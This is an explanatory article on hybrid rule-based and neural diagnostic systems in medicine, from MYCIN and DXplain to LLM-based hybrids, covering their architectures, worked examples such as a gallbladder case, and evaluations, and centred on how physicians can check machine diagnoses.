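# Hybrid symbolic and neural systems in medicine and the physician's check on machine diagnoses

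## What is a hybrid diagnostic system, and what does it mean for a physician to check it?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient's diagnosis or treatment. Some developers build it by writing medical knowledge as explicit if-then statements, called expert rules, for a program to apply. Others train a neural model, a program that learns its behaviour from data and stores the result as numerical weights. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural models. A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system combines the two approaches, so that explicit knowledge and a neural model both shape the output. The usual safeguard for all of these systems is physician review, in which a physician examines the output and can accept, change or reject it before it affects the patient.

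*Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example involving pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. A neural network trained on chest X-rays takes in the image as a long list of numbers and outputs only a verdict, effusion or no effusion. The example pairs this network with a rule that if the heart is enlarged (A) and the diaphragm is obscured (B), then there is a pleural effusion (C), written (A and B) → C. A physician who can see the rule can check the X-ray to see whether the diaphragm is obscured, and consider whether the rule suits this patient.

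The rule is medically crude. Fluid can collect around the lung of someone whose heart is a normal size, for instance after pneumonia, and the rule does not cover that patient. The network might still recognize such a case, because it learned from images and not from the rule. But it might also have learned to rely on some accidental feature of its training images, and a mismatch with the rule could reveal that. The basic argument for combining the two parts is that they tend to make different mistakes.

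Researchers have not agreed on which systems count as hybrid. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues leave open whether the learning part must be neural, and whether a language model that looks up facts in a knowledge graph (a database of linked medical facts) qualifies. A broad definition is more useful for thinking about physician review, because the physician's check depends on whether explicit knowledge influenced the answer and whether the physician can inspect the symbolic layer, the part of the system that holds that knowledge.

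### The medical expert systems

Rules came first. In 1972 physicians and computer scientists at Stanford began work on MYCIN, a program that advised on antibiotics for serious infections. MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal. To decide whether a certain bacterium was a likely cause, it looked up the rules that led to that conclusion, then the facts those rules required, and asked the physician for any fact it could not derive. Each rule carried a certainty factor, a number for how far the evidence *e* should strengthen the hypothesis *h*. For supporting evidence it roughly approximated

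(P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

so a finding that raised the probability of a bacterium from 0.2 to 0.6 would earn a factor of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. In practice the numbers also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave the organism untreated, as MYCIN's designers acknowledge in their retrospective chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*.

The program performed well when tested on written cases. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, asked eight outside specialists to rate prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases, without telling them that a computer had written some. The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for five Stanford faculty members and 30% for a medical student. Ten cases is a small sample, and everyone worked from written summaries. The designers had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards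 but never did, and they retired its infectious-disease knowledge in 1978. To consult MYCIN, a physician had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions in the program's order, and could not volunteer even the most important fact.

MYCIN established the idea that physicians reviewing a program's advice should be able to examine its reasoning. When the program asked for information, a user could type WHY to see the rule that required it. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a fact the program had already established. The designers assumed that physicians would not take advice from a program whose reasoning they could not examine.

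At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople built INTERNIST-1, a program meant to cover all of internal medicine. It stored a profile of each disease. Every finding in a profile had one score for how strongly it pointed to the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it. A disease gained points for the findings it explained, and lost points for expected findings that the patient lacked and for findings it left unexplained. A sign that occurs in only one disease was worth 80 points, and the program accepted a diagnosis only when it led the next one by 90 points.

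*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 published cases containing 43 major diagnoses. The program missed 18 of them, the hospital's own clinicians missed 15, and the experts who had discussed the cases in print missed 8. The comparison favored the program because the team used only cases whose major diseases were already in its knowledge base. They concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

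Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), was less ambitious. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a full INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, and that few clinicians facing a hard case were completely unable to diagnose it themselves. The team gave up what Miller calls the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the physician hands over the facts and waits for a verdict. QMR instead answered narrower questions in seconds or minutes, and could critique a diagnosis that the physician proposed.

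Massachusetts General Hospital began developing DXplain in 1984, and the program is still in use. It takes a patient's findings and ranks the diseases that might explain them, with the reasons for each. The hospital's *Using decision support to help explain clinical manifestations of disease* reports that the first release, in 1986, covered about 500 diseases and the current version covers more than 2,400. It also warns against using the program as a substitute for a physician's own decision. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested DXplain, QMR and two competitors, and similarly concluded that these were tools for physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. From early on, the developers and evaluators of these programs counted on the physician to filter the output.

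Keeping such programs up to date took a great deal of work. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that asking experts to tell everything they knew was useless, so the programmers had to draw out the knowledge by arguing over particular difficult patients. For INTERNIST-1 and QMR, a contributor typically read full-time for two to four weeks about a single disease, and Miller puts the total effort at about 50 person-years. When Pople designed a richer version that could represent how an illness changes over time, Myers replied that he had already given the project a person-decade and did not have a person-century left.

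The other major limitation was input. Someone had to look at the X-ray, decide that the diaphragm was obscured, and enter that finding in the program's vocabulary, which for INTERNIST-1 had about 3,550 terms. MYCIN's team tried to have the program extract facts from written case descriptions, but it missed many of them. The program also could not detect an absurd input unless someone had anticipated it. When the computer scientist John McCarthy deliberately entered a male patient as the source of a sample of amniotic fluid, MYCIN accepted it.

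### Why neural models alone worry clinicians

Neural models largely remove the input problem because they can work directly from an image or a page of notes. They also don't need anyone to write the rules. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease* describes preliminary work by DXplain's developers on a proposed hybrid, in which a language model extracts the findings from a clinician's narrative so that a program like DXplain can reason over them.

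The drawback is that physicians can't see the grounds for the answer. A network's weights do not correspond to statements that a physician could agree or disagree with, and no equivalent of MYCIN's WHY command reliably returns the actual basis of the output. Developers can generate an explanation afterward, but in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that such explanations only approximate the model's computation and can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

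Language models can also invent facts, making a false statement about a drug or a test result as fluently as a true one. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious-disease consultation, argues that clinicians easily overlook these false statements because people tend to defer to automated aids. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the remaining errors are not necessarily easier to catch. People are least likely to notice a system's mistakes when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and when they are near the end of a shift, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article.

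The same article describes how a learned model, given data from a patient unlike those in its training data, may return a confident estimate that a tumour is probably benign, and a busy clinician may then stop looking. A well-designed device would instead stop or signal that something was wrong. A symbolic layer can help only if someone has written a rule that the output violates.

### Where the physician's check can occur

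Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital short of breath. Staff take a chest X-ray and record the history and blood results. A neural network processes the X-ray and outputs two findings, an enlarged heart and an obscured diaphragm. The symbolic layer applies its rule to them, and "pleural effusion" appears on a screen with the two findings underneath. A physician considers the diagnosis and findings and orders treatment, perhaps draining the fluid with a needle.

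The physician can examine the findings and the rule as well as the diagnosis. The network may have misread the diaphragm, in which case the rule will carry the mistake into the diagnosis. Or both findings may be correct and the rule wrong for this patient. How likely the physician is to notice either error depends partly on when they see the output, and hospitals can arrange this timing in several ways.

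The physician may read the X-ray before seeing the machine's output. The MYCIN group tried a version of this in ONCOCIN, a program for planning cancer treatment. The physician entered a plan, and the program interrupted only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own. Sánchez likewise proposes that clinicians form their hypotheses before consulting the system and treat its output as one more piece of evidence. This proposal is a conceptual model, not a tested procedure. Reading first takes the most time because the physician still does the whole job.

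Reading alongside the machine is quicker. During a colonoscopy, for example, detection software can mark suspicious spots on the live video while the physician examines the same tissue. The physician can inspect each mark immediately, but no longer forms an opinion independently of the machine.

A hospital can save more labour by having the physician look only at the cases the machine flags, but then the physician doesn't check the cases it misses. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. It is a learned statistical model, simpler than a neural network and not a hybrid. Sánchez reports that when outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, it had missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Even a clinician who carefully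 examined every alert would have learned nothing from the model about the patients it missed. The clinician also couldn't easily have discovered how poor the model was overall, because alerts arrive one patient at a time.

Finally, the physician may sign off after the machine has drafted a complete report. This counts as physician review only if the physician signs before treatment begins. A later signature is an audit, which may help future patients.

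### How the check goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. Researchers first described it in aviation. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* defines two kinds of mistake it produces. A commission error is following incorrect advice. For example, a physician orders a needle procedure because the system flagged an effusion that isn't there. An omission error is failing to act because no prompt came, as when the system misses an effusion and the physician moves on to the next film.

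Physicians also misread X-rays without a machine's advice, so a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice is not enough to show automation bias. Showing that bias requires knowing how often similar physicians err unaided. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that made this comparison. Participants prescribed with correct alerts, faulty alerts or no decision support, and the faulty alerts led to both kinds of error. The experiment studied prescription alerts and, like most research on automation bias, did not test a hybrid diagnostic system.

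An override is a clinician's rejection of an alert or recommendation, whether or not the rejection was right. A high override rate could mean that physicians are catching the machine's mistakes or that they are dismissing good advice. Telling the two apart requires comparing each decision with a reference standard, the diagnosis treated as correct for scoring. Omission errors never appear among overrides because there was no alert to reject.

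### Advice and control

In all of these arrangements, the machine gives advice and a person acts on it. A closed-loop device instead measures the patient continually and adjusts the treatment itself. An automated insulin system, for instance, reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and changes the pump's delivery accordingly. A physician chooses the settings beforehand and can study the records later, but does not approve each dose.

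The same calculation can be used for advice or control. An insulin dose calculated by software is advice if the software displays it for a nurse to confirm, but control if the software sends it directly to the pump. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if nobody responds. Advice changes nothing until someone acts on it, which may be dangerous if the patient needs treatment, whereas a closed-loop device keeps adjusting the dose.

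A program can be an adviser even when the patient's life depends on the equipment involved. In the years after MYCIN, the Stanford group built VM, a program that followed intensive-care patients on mechanical ventilators. It periodically printed an interpretation of the patient's condition and offered a suggestion when one seemed necessary. VM was an adviser because a clinician had to read the printout and change the ventilator's settings.

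## How are the rules and the neural model combined?

What a physician can examine in a hybrid system depends largely on how the system uses its rules. When the rules run after a neural network, the physician can look at the findings that went into them and the conclusion that came out. The physician may see only a prediction if developers used the rules just to train the network.

Kierner and colleagues (2023) sorted medical hybrids into five architectures, using written descriptions and informal diagrams. *A Boxology-Based Analysis of Design Patterns for Neuro-Symbolic Medical Decision Making Systems* (Ng, ten Teije and van Harmelen, 2025) redrew the five in a standard notation of boxes and arrows and refined them across 68 published systems. The notation shows only which parts a system has and what passes between them, so a program that reads X-rays and one that predicts diabetes can have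 the same diagram. *Design patterns for neuro-symbolic medical decision support systems* (van Harmelen, 2026) described about 40 systems using only variations on the same five patterns.

### Five architectures

In the pleural effusion example, a network first reads the X-ray, and a rule then supplies the diagnosis. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe a prototype patient monitor that follows the same order. Its neural models look for patterns in vital signs, and written rules determine whether a pattern needs attention. *Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* describes a similar system for text, in which the language model GPT-4 extracts candidate facts from imaging reports and a rule-based expert system processes them.

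In a network-first system, the physician can inspect each reported finding and each rule that fired, but not how the network arrived at the finding. The name of a finding can also mislead. In a chest X-ray project that Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe, researchers tied groups of a network's internal units to named medical concepts, but found no guarantee that those units responded to medically relevant parts of the image unless experts had defined the regions.

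In a variant of the network-first design, the rules filter the network's finished prediction. *Medical-informed machine learning* (Sirocchi et al., 2024) lists several things a filter might do with a prediction that conflicts with medical knowledge: discard it, flag it, lower its confidence, or call a second learned model to try again. A physician reviewing the output can see from a flag that something is wrong, but a discarded prediction may leave no sign that it existed.

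Developers can instead put the rules first, to choose what the network receives. This is common in software for rare diseases, where there are few patients to learn from. The review *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases* covers 13 hybrids, eight of which used medical knowledge to select a patient's relevant features before applying a data-driven method. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues give an imaging example, a software framework called SimpleMind. One of its applications checks the position of a breathing tube on a chest X-ray. There were too few labelled images to train a network to find the tube anywhere in the picture, so the developers used explicit knowledge of chest anatomy and of how clinicians place these tubes to mark out a search area, and the network analyses only that area.

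A physician can check whether the search area, or the list of selected features, makes sense for the patient. This check matters because the network can't recover anything the rules have excluded. For example, the search area might miss a badly misplaced tube, which is the kind the physician most needs to know about.

A third option is to use the rules during training. One common method adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

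total error = prediction error + λ × rule violation

The developers of a diabetes model may want it to respect the rule that very high blood glucose means diabetes. Training then adjusts the model's weights to minimize its error on the data plus λ times a penalty, which grows whenever the model gives a low probability of diabetes to someone with very high glucose. The number λ sets how much the rule counts relative to the data. If λ is too small, the rule has no effect, and if it is too large, the model may follow a crude rule even where the data show an exception. Sirocchi and colleagues, who used diabetes as their case study, identify two main challenges in adding medical knowledge to a learned model: tuning how much the knowledge contributes and representing it well.

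A model trained this way contains no rule that a physician could read. The penalty makes violations less likely but does not prevent them. A hospital could run the model on many cases and count how often it breaks the rule, but a physician with one patient sees only a prediction.

In the parallel architecture, the rules and the learned model each assess the patient separately, and an arbiter combines the results. In two of the rare-disease systems, one side measures how closely the patient's signs match a reference description of each disease, and the other applies machine learning. The arbiter might be a vote, a fixed policy of preferring one side, or another learned model. If the system displays both assessments and not just the arbiter's choice, the physician can see where they disagree and examine those cases more closely.

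The remaining architecture embeds the rules in the network, so that parts of the network compute the "and" and "or" of a medical rule. It is the most mathematical of the five. In principle, it lets a physician read the trained network as a rule.

### A logical neural network for diabetes

In *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) built such a network to predict diabetes. Their data came from 768 Pima women, members of a Native American group with high rates of the disease. The data included eight numbers for each woman: age, number of pregnancies, blood glucose two hours into a glucose tolerance test, insulin, blood pressure, skinfold thickness, body mass index (BMI), and a score for family history. The researchers wrote several candidate rules by hand. The simplest was that a woman has diabetes if her glucose is above θ₁ and her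 BMI is above θ₂. The network learned the thresholds.

Ordinary logic is hard to train in this way. Training makes small changes to a model's numbers and keeps those that reduce the error, but a small change to a strict threshold usually leaves every patient on the same side of it. A logical neural network therefore gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. For a condition such as "glucose is above θ", the degree of truth is

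f · σ(f − θ)

where f is the patient's measurement, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when f is exactly at the threshold.

The network then joins conditions with a weighted "and". If x and y are the degrees of truth of two conditions,

x AND y = β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y)

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1. The term 1 − x is the amount by which the first condition falls short of being fully true. The formula multiplies each shortfall by a weight and subtracts it from β. Take β = 1.4 and both weights as 1.5. Two conditions that are each true to degree 0.9 give 1.4 − 0.15 − 0.15, which is 1.1 and so counts as 1. If the second condition is true only to degree 0.2, the result drops to 0.05. A single failed condition is enough to defeat the rule, as one would want from an "and".

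The weighted "or" comes from the "and", using the fact that "x or y" is false only when both are false:

x OR y = 1 − [(1 − x) AND (1 − y)]

Without constraints, training could change the weights so that an "and" no longer works as one. If w₂ fell to zero, for example, the second condition would have no effect. The method therefore imposes three inequalities that use a number α, which the developers choose between ½ and 1. A statement counts as true if its degree is at least α, and as false if it is at most 1 − α.

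β − (1 − α)(w₁ + w₂) ≥ α

β − αw₁ ≤ 1 − α

β − αw₂ ≤ 1 − α

The first inequality ensures that two true conditions give a true result. The other two ensure that one false condition gives a false result, even if the other is completely true. The numbers in the example above satisfy all three inequalities when α = 0.8.

Training adjusts β, the weights and the thresholds to make the predicted probabilities match the women's actual diagnoses. It does not change which measurements appear in a rule or how "and" and "or" connect them. The people who write the rule make those choices, and a poor choice can ruin the model. One hand-written rule that required a family history, high insulin and older age together found fewer than 4% of the women with diabetes.

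After training, anyone can read the rule back by putting the learned thresholds into it. One of the two most accurate models predicts diabetes if

(glucose > 57.77 and insulin > 395.61 and BMI > 20.46 and pregnancies > 3.45) or (family-history score > 0.60 and insulin > 427.63)

A physician can read this rule easily but would probably object to it. The usual diagnostic cutoff for glucose at two hours is 200 mg/dL, and the median in this group was 117, so nearly every woman would exceed the rule's threshold of 57.77. The BMI threshold of 20.46 is within the healthy range. Lu and colleagues suggest that low thresholds compensate for the strictness of requiring several conditions together. If so, the physician can't judge each threshold against a textbook, because each makes sense only alongside the others.

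The thresholds aren't true cutoffs either, because the S-shaped function passes smoothly through them. A woman slightly below a threshold gets nearly the same score as a woman slightly above it. Any useful solution of the three inequalities has weights of at least 1, yet all the weights in the published diagrams are below 1. Either the diagrams show rescaled weights or the training relaxed the inequalities. The published weights can still serve as a rough guide to which conditions matter most, but a reader shouldn't assume that this "and" is strict.

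The data also contain zeros for glucose, blood pressure and BMI, which are impossible values in a living person. These zeros are almost certainly missing measurements, but that can't be seen from the rule. A program that applies the rule to such a record will treat an unmeasured glucose as an extremely low one.

Even so, the rule in a logical neural network has an important advantage because it is the computation that produces the answer. Some other systems display rules that had no part in producing the answer. For example, Doctor XAI, which Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe, explains a neural network's prediction from a patient's hospital record. It generates artificial patients similar to the real one, runs the network on them, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The tree reproduced the network's behaviour with a fidelity of up to 0.89, where 1 would be perfect.

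### Language models and the authority of the rules

Newer hybrids often use a large language model as the neural part. *Design patterns for large language model based neuro-symbolic systems* (De Boer et al., 2025) extends design patterns to these hybrids. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, a systematic review of 21 studies, sorts medical systems into four patterns by symbolic authority, which is how much control explicit knowledge has over the final answer.

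The rules have the least authority in structured output, where the language model must answer in a fixed form with approved terms. Software can then reject a tumour stage that doesn't exist, but it can't tell whether a valid stage is the right one for this patient. *Can chatGPT-4o reliably standardize PSMA PET/CT and PET/MRI reports using PROMISE V2* tested how well the model converted free-text scan reports on prostate cancer into a standard classification. For one type of scan, PET/CT, it gave the correct tumour stage in only 57.7% of reports, although raters found its stated reasons highly plausible. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do better, but a physician still can't take a correctly filled form and a sensible explanation as evidence that the content is right.

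In rule-guided generation, developers write the medical rules into the prompt, the text that instructs the model. *AI Agents for Multimodal Oncology Diagnosis* describes a test in which two language models staged prostate cancers from 80 Turkish-language scan reports, using prompts that contained official staging criteria and a few worked examples. The models staged most of the cancers correctly. Their errors were concentrated in equivocal findings, and included assigning too high a stage when a lesion was ambiguous. Such errors are likely because the criteria link findings to stages but do not always define whether a faint spot on a scan counts as a finding. The physician can read the rules in the prompt but cannot be sure that the model followed them.

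In knowledge retrieval, the system searches a guideline, database or knowledge graph for facts relevant to the patient and gives them to the model. Lu and colleagues mention Dr.Knows, which uses a graph built from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of linked medical vocabularies. The physician can check the retrieved facts against their source, an advantage over a model that answers from its weights alone. But the language model still writes the diagnosis, and Lu and colleagues argue that displaying a path through the graph does not let the physician inspect the model's reasoning. The review ranks retrieval above rule-guided generation in authority. The difference seems fairly small, since the model can disregard the facts or rules it is given.

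Of the four patterns, iterative validation gives the rules the most authority. The language model proposes an answer, and the symbolic layer checks it against the rules. If the answer breaks a rule, the symbolic layer can veto it or send it back for another attempt. For example, if the model recommends penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, a rule can block the recommendation, whereas in the other three patterns it could reach the physician.

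The review found that reported improvements were larger when the symbolic layer had more authority, though it rated all 21 studies at high risk of bias. Iterative validation also adds delay and expense, with response times of 2 to 88 seconds and running costs up to 100 times as high in some systems. A wait of 88 seconds is tolerable for a ward consultation, but not when a patient needs a response within seconds. Greater authority also makes the system more dependent on the symbolic layer, so a fault there does more damage.

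### A gallbladder case

Acute cholecystitis is inflammation of the gallbladder, usually caused by a gallstone blocking its outlet. *Tokyo Guidelines 2018* (Yokoe, Hata and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard criteria for diagnosing it and grading its severity. *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* (2026) describes a hybrid system that a team in Turkey built around these guidelines.

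The guidelines divide the evidence into three groups. Group A covers local signs, such as pain or tenderness below the right ribs, or Murphy's sign, in which the patient catches their breath when an examiner presses there. Group B covers signs of inflammation in the whole body. In the Turkish system these are a temperature above 38 °C, a white cell count above 10,000/μL, or a C-reactive protein of at least 3 mg/dL. Group C covers imaging findings, including a gallbladder wall at least 4 mm thick. The diagnosis is suspected if the patient has one item from A and one from B, and definite if there is also an imaging finding.

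The severity rules then assign a grade, which largely determines the treatment. BMJ Best Practice lists the same thresholds for the criteria shown here.

| Grade | Criteria (any one is enough for Grades II and III) | Treatment in the system's rules |
|---|---|---|
| III, severe | Failure of an organ system, for example creatinine above 2.0 mg/dL, platelets below 100,000/μL, or reduced consciousness | Support the failing organs, drain the gallbladder urgently in most patients, and remove it after recovery |
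| II, moderate | White cells above 18,000/μL, a tender mass that can be felt, symptoms for more than 72 hours, or marked local inflammation | Early keyhole removal by an experienced surgeon if the patient is at low surgical risk; otherwise medical treatment and drainage first |
| I, mild | None of the above | Early keyhole removal if the patient is fit enough |

The system combines the network-first and parallel architectures. Two language models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2, process a written case, and each independently selects an answer and outputs a confidence level. A neural extractor also picks out laboratory values, imaging findings, symptoms and their duration. Software matches these to concepts in the knowledge base, so different phrases for the same symptom count as one. The rules then derive a diagnosis, a grade and a treatment, and the system records which rules fired. If the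 language models disagree, an arbiter weighs their answers by confidence and rejects any that violate the guidelines.

Suppose a patient at low surgical risk has Murphy's sign, a temperature of 38.6 °C, 19,000 white cells per microlitre, and a gallbladder wall 5 mm thick. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, is 1.1 mg/dL, and there are no signs of failure in other organs. Murphy's sign satisfies group A, the fever and the white cell count each satisfy group B, and the thickened wall satisfies group C, so the diagnosis is definite acute cholecystitis.

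The severity rules first test for organ failure. Creatinine of 1.1 is below the limit of 2.0, so Grade III does not apply. The white cell count is above 18,000, which is enough for Grade II. The system recommends early surgery, and a physician can confirm every step by comparing the numbers with the guidelines.

Now suppose the patient's notes also mention a creatinine of 2.1 from an illness last year, and the neural extractor picks up that number instead of the current one. The diagnosis is still correct, but 2.1 is above the rules' cutoff of 2.0 for kidney failure, so they assign Grade III. The recommended treatment changes to organ support and urgent drainage, with surgery after recovery. A patient with working kidneys may then have a drain inserted through the skin and wait for an operation that could have gone ahead.

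No rule has failed in this example, because the guidelines require Grade III for a creatinine of 2.1. Rules can check whether a conclusion follows from the facts, but they can't by themselves check whether the facts are true.

The rules' authority can make the error worse. Suppose GPT-5.2 reads the current creatinine correctly and recommends surgery, while Gemini makes the same mistake as the extractor and recommends drainage. The arbiter's guideline check could then reject the correct answer, because early surgery conflicts with the rules for a Grade III patient. It is unclear how firmly it would do so. In the written description, the check rejects such answers outright, but the arbiter's published prompt lists any violations alongside the two models' confidence and reasoning and requests a final answer. Unlike a veto in ordinary program code, which always takes effect, a veto in a prompt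 works only if the model follows it.

A physician could miss this mistake. In the sample output that the developers published for another patient, the knowledge-base section lists "Creatinine > 2.0 mg/dL" with a tick beside it. That line gives the threshold but not the patient's own value, its date, or its source. A physician reviewing our patient in the same format would see no flaw in the reasoning unless they remembered the current creatinine or opened the laboratory results. Showing "2.1 mg/dL, March of last year" would make the error much easier to see.

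Two investigators encoded the guidelines separately and resolved their differences, and a specialist surgeon reviewed the result. The knowledge base then gave the expected answer on ten further written cases. This is good evidence that the rules match the guidelines, but much weaker evidence that extraction works, because the team tested the system on tidy cases written for the purpose. The team acknowledges that real records are often incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently formatted.

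A rule can also be incomplete even when all its thresholds are right. GPnotebook's *Diagnostic criteria for acute cholecystitis* notes that the physician should exclude acute hepatitis, chronic cholecystitis and other acute abdominal diseases. The rules described for the Turkish system contain only the three groups of evidence, so a physician reviewing their output still has to consider what else could explain the same findings.

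Extra rules can easily block some input errors, such as a creatinine of 210 mg/dL. But a range check won't catch a mistaken value of 2.1, because that value is plausible. Taking creatinine directly from the laboratory's database, which stores it as a dated number, can prevent this error. Other findings, such as Murphy's sign in an examiner's notes or the shadow of a diaphragm on an X-ray, aren't stored that way, so a fallible reader has to turn the evidence into a fact.

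Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues list this conversion, and how to carry uncertainty through it, among the unsolved engineering problems of hybrid systems. An extractor might assign only a 60% probability to 2.1 being the current creatinine. If it passes only the number to a rule with a threshold of 2.0, the rule classifies the patient as having kidney failure regardless of that uncertainty.

Another possible remedy is to check the extracted facts before any rule runs. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 58-year-old man with chest heaviness when climbing stairs. A language model turns the note into short statements, such as chest pain on exertion, a history of smoking, and a normal troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases). A second pass by a language model compares each statement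 with the note. If the first pass had wrongly included nausea, the second should remove it, because the man denied having any. The system also weights each symptom, so mild breathlessness counts for less than severe breathlessness. A program in the logic language Prolog then applies the rules and returns stable angina, chest pain caused by a restricted blood supply to the heart during exertion.

The second pass should catch many invented details. It is less certain to catch our creatinine error, because 2.1 does appear in the notes and only its date is wrong. Fan and colleagues attach times to symptoms, and doing the same for laboratory values might help. But the checker is also a language model, so it may misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way.

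Missing facts are even harder to catch. In the Prolog example, the rule for stable angina requires chest pain, exertion, a risk factor, and no raised troponin on record. Prolog treats that last condition as satisfied whenever it can't find a raised troponin among the facts. If the man's troponin were raised and the extractor left it out, the program would return stable angina for a patient who may be having a heart attack. The second pass, as described, would miss the omission because it only compares each extracted statement with the note, and a physician who checked only the listed facts would miss it too.

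## Do hybrids diagnose better than rules or neural models alone?

Hybrids have usually beaten the language models that researchers compared them with, but it is often unclear how much the rules contributed. Determining whether hybrids diagnose better than either part alone requires testing the rules, the neural model, and the combination on the same cases, which researchers have rarely done. Some of the highest scores also come from extracting facts from finished reports, which is not diagnosis.

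### Extracting facts from reports

*LLMs Improve Pulmonary Embolism CT Labelling*, a trade-press article, describes a comparison of three ways to label CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Researchers used rules, language models, and a hybrid in which a language model handled only the fields that the rules could not resolve. The hybrid did best, followed by the language models and then the rules. The researchers wanted to assemble groups of patients for research, and the system worked from finalised reports, so the diagnostic work was already complete.

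*Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* describes a similar task in prostate cancer. The researchers extracted 26 items from each of 206 consecutive PET/CT reports, for a total of 5,356 data points. GPT-4 proposed the facts and a rule-based expert system checked them. The researchers then used the results to answer three questions about each patient, and compared the hybrid with physicians and with GPT-4 alone.

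| Question | GPT-4 alone | Physicians | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient qualify for a study? (F1) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Has the cancer returned? (F1) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| What was the PSA level? (correct) | 96.6% | 98.1% | 100% |

PSA is prostate-specific antigen, a protein that doctors measure in the blood to follow the disease. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the system's positive answers that are right and R is the share of actual positives that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

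The hybrid was clearly better than GPT-4 alone but only slightly better than the physicians. If the PSA result covers all 206 reports, GPT-4 got about seven wrong and the physicians about four. The only large gain was on study inclusion, possibly because inclusion depends on several criteria at once, and once a program has the facts, it can apply the criteria exactly.

The hybrid extracted information from the radiologist's report and did not have to interpret the scan. If the radiologist had overlooked a tumour in the spine, the hybrid could have extracted every item in the report correctly and still passed on the wrong diagnosis.

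GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones make fewer errors for the rules to fix. The review *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* describes a test in which five language models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, converted free-text prostate MRI reports into structured data. Without a symbolic layer, their average accuracy was generally above 96%, and the best reached 98.6%. Results were weaker where the model had to classify the disease rather than just copy a measurement. *Can chatGPT-4o reliably standardize PSMA PET/CT and PET/MRI reports* reports an overall staging accuracy of 79.8% for PET/CT and 91.0% for PET/MRI.

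Rules may not help much with the report fields that need clinical interpretation. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) studied ultrasound reports on endometriosis (a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere) and found that better prompts reduced a language model's errors only slightly. It recommends that software flag the errors a rule can verify and that people concentrate on the fields that need interpretation.

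### Rules against language models on difficult cases

The argument for hybrids depends on rules and neural models making different mistakes. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, provide some evidence for this, although they did not test a hybrid. They gave 36 difficult cases to DXplain, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, and considered the top 25 diagnoses from each. The cases were more than 20 years old but apparently unpublished, so they probably weren't in the language models' training data.

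The language models read the case descriptions directly. DXplain can't, so six physicians marked the findings in the text and two of the study's authors translated them into the program's vocabulary. In a hybrid, a language model would have to do this skilled work.

With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 26 cases (72%), GPT-4 in 23 (64%) and Gemini in 21 (58%). Without them, the counts were 20, 15 and 14. None of these differences was statistically significant. A busy physician might read only the top of the list, where every system did much worse. Even with laboratory results, DXplain placed the correct diagnosis among its first five in only 14 cases, GPT-4 in 13 and Gemini in 8.

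Feldman and colleagues ran several versions of each case, with more or less information. DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in at least one version of 27 cases, and at least one of the two language models listed it in 6 of the 9 that DXplain missed. Together, the three systems found 33 of the 36 diagnoses. That is an upper limit on what combining them could achieve, because someone would still have to pick the right diagnosis from as many as 75 suggestions for each version of a case.

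Feldman and colleagues suggest asking a language model to reconsider its list of diagnoses in light of those that only DXplain proposed. They also propose a hybrid in which a language model would extract the findings for DXplain, but they do not appear to have published a test of it.

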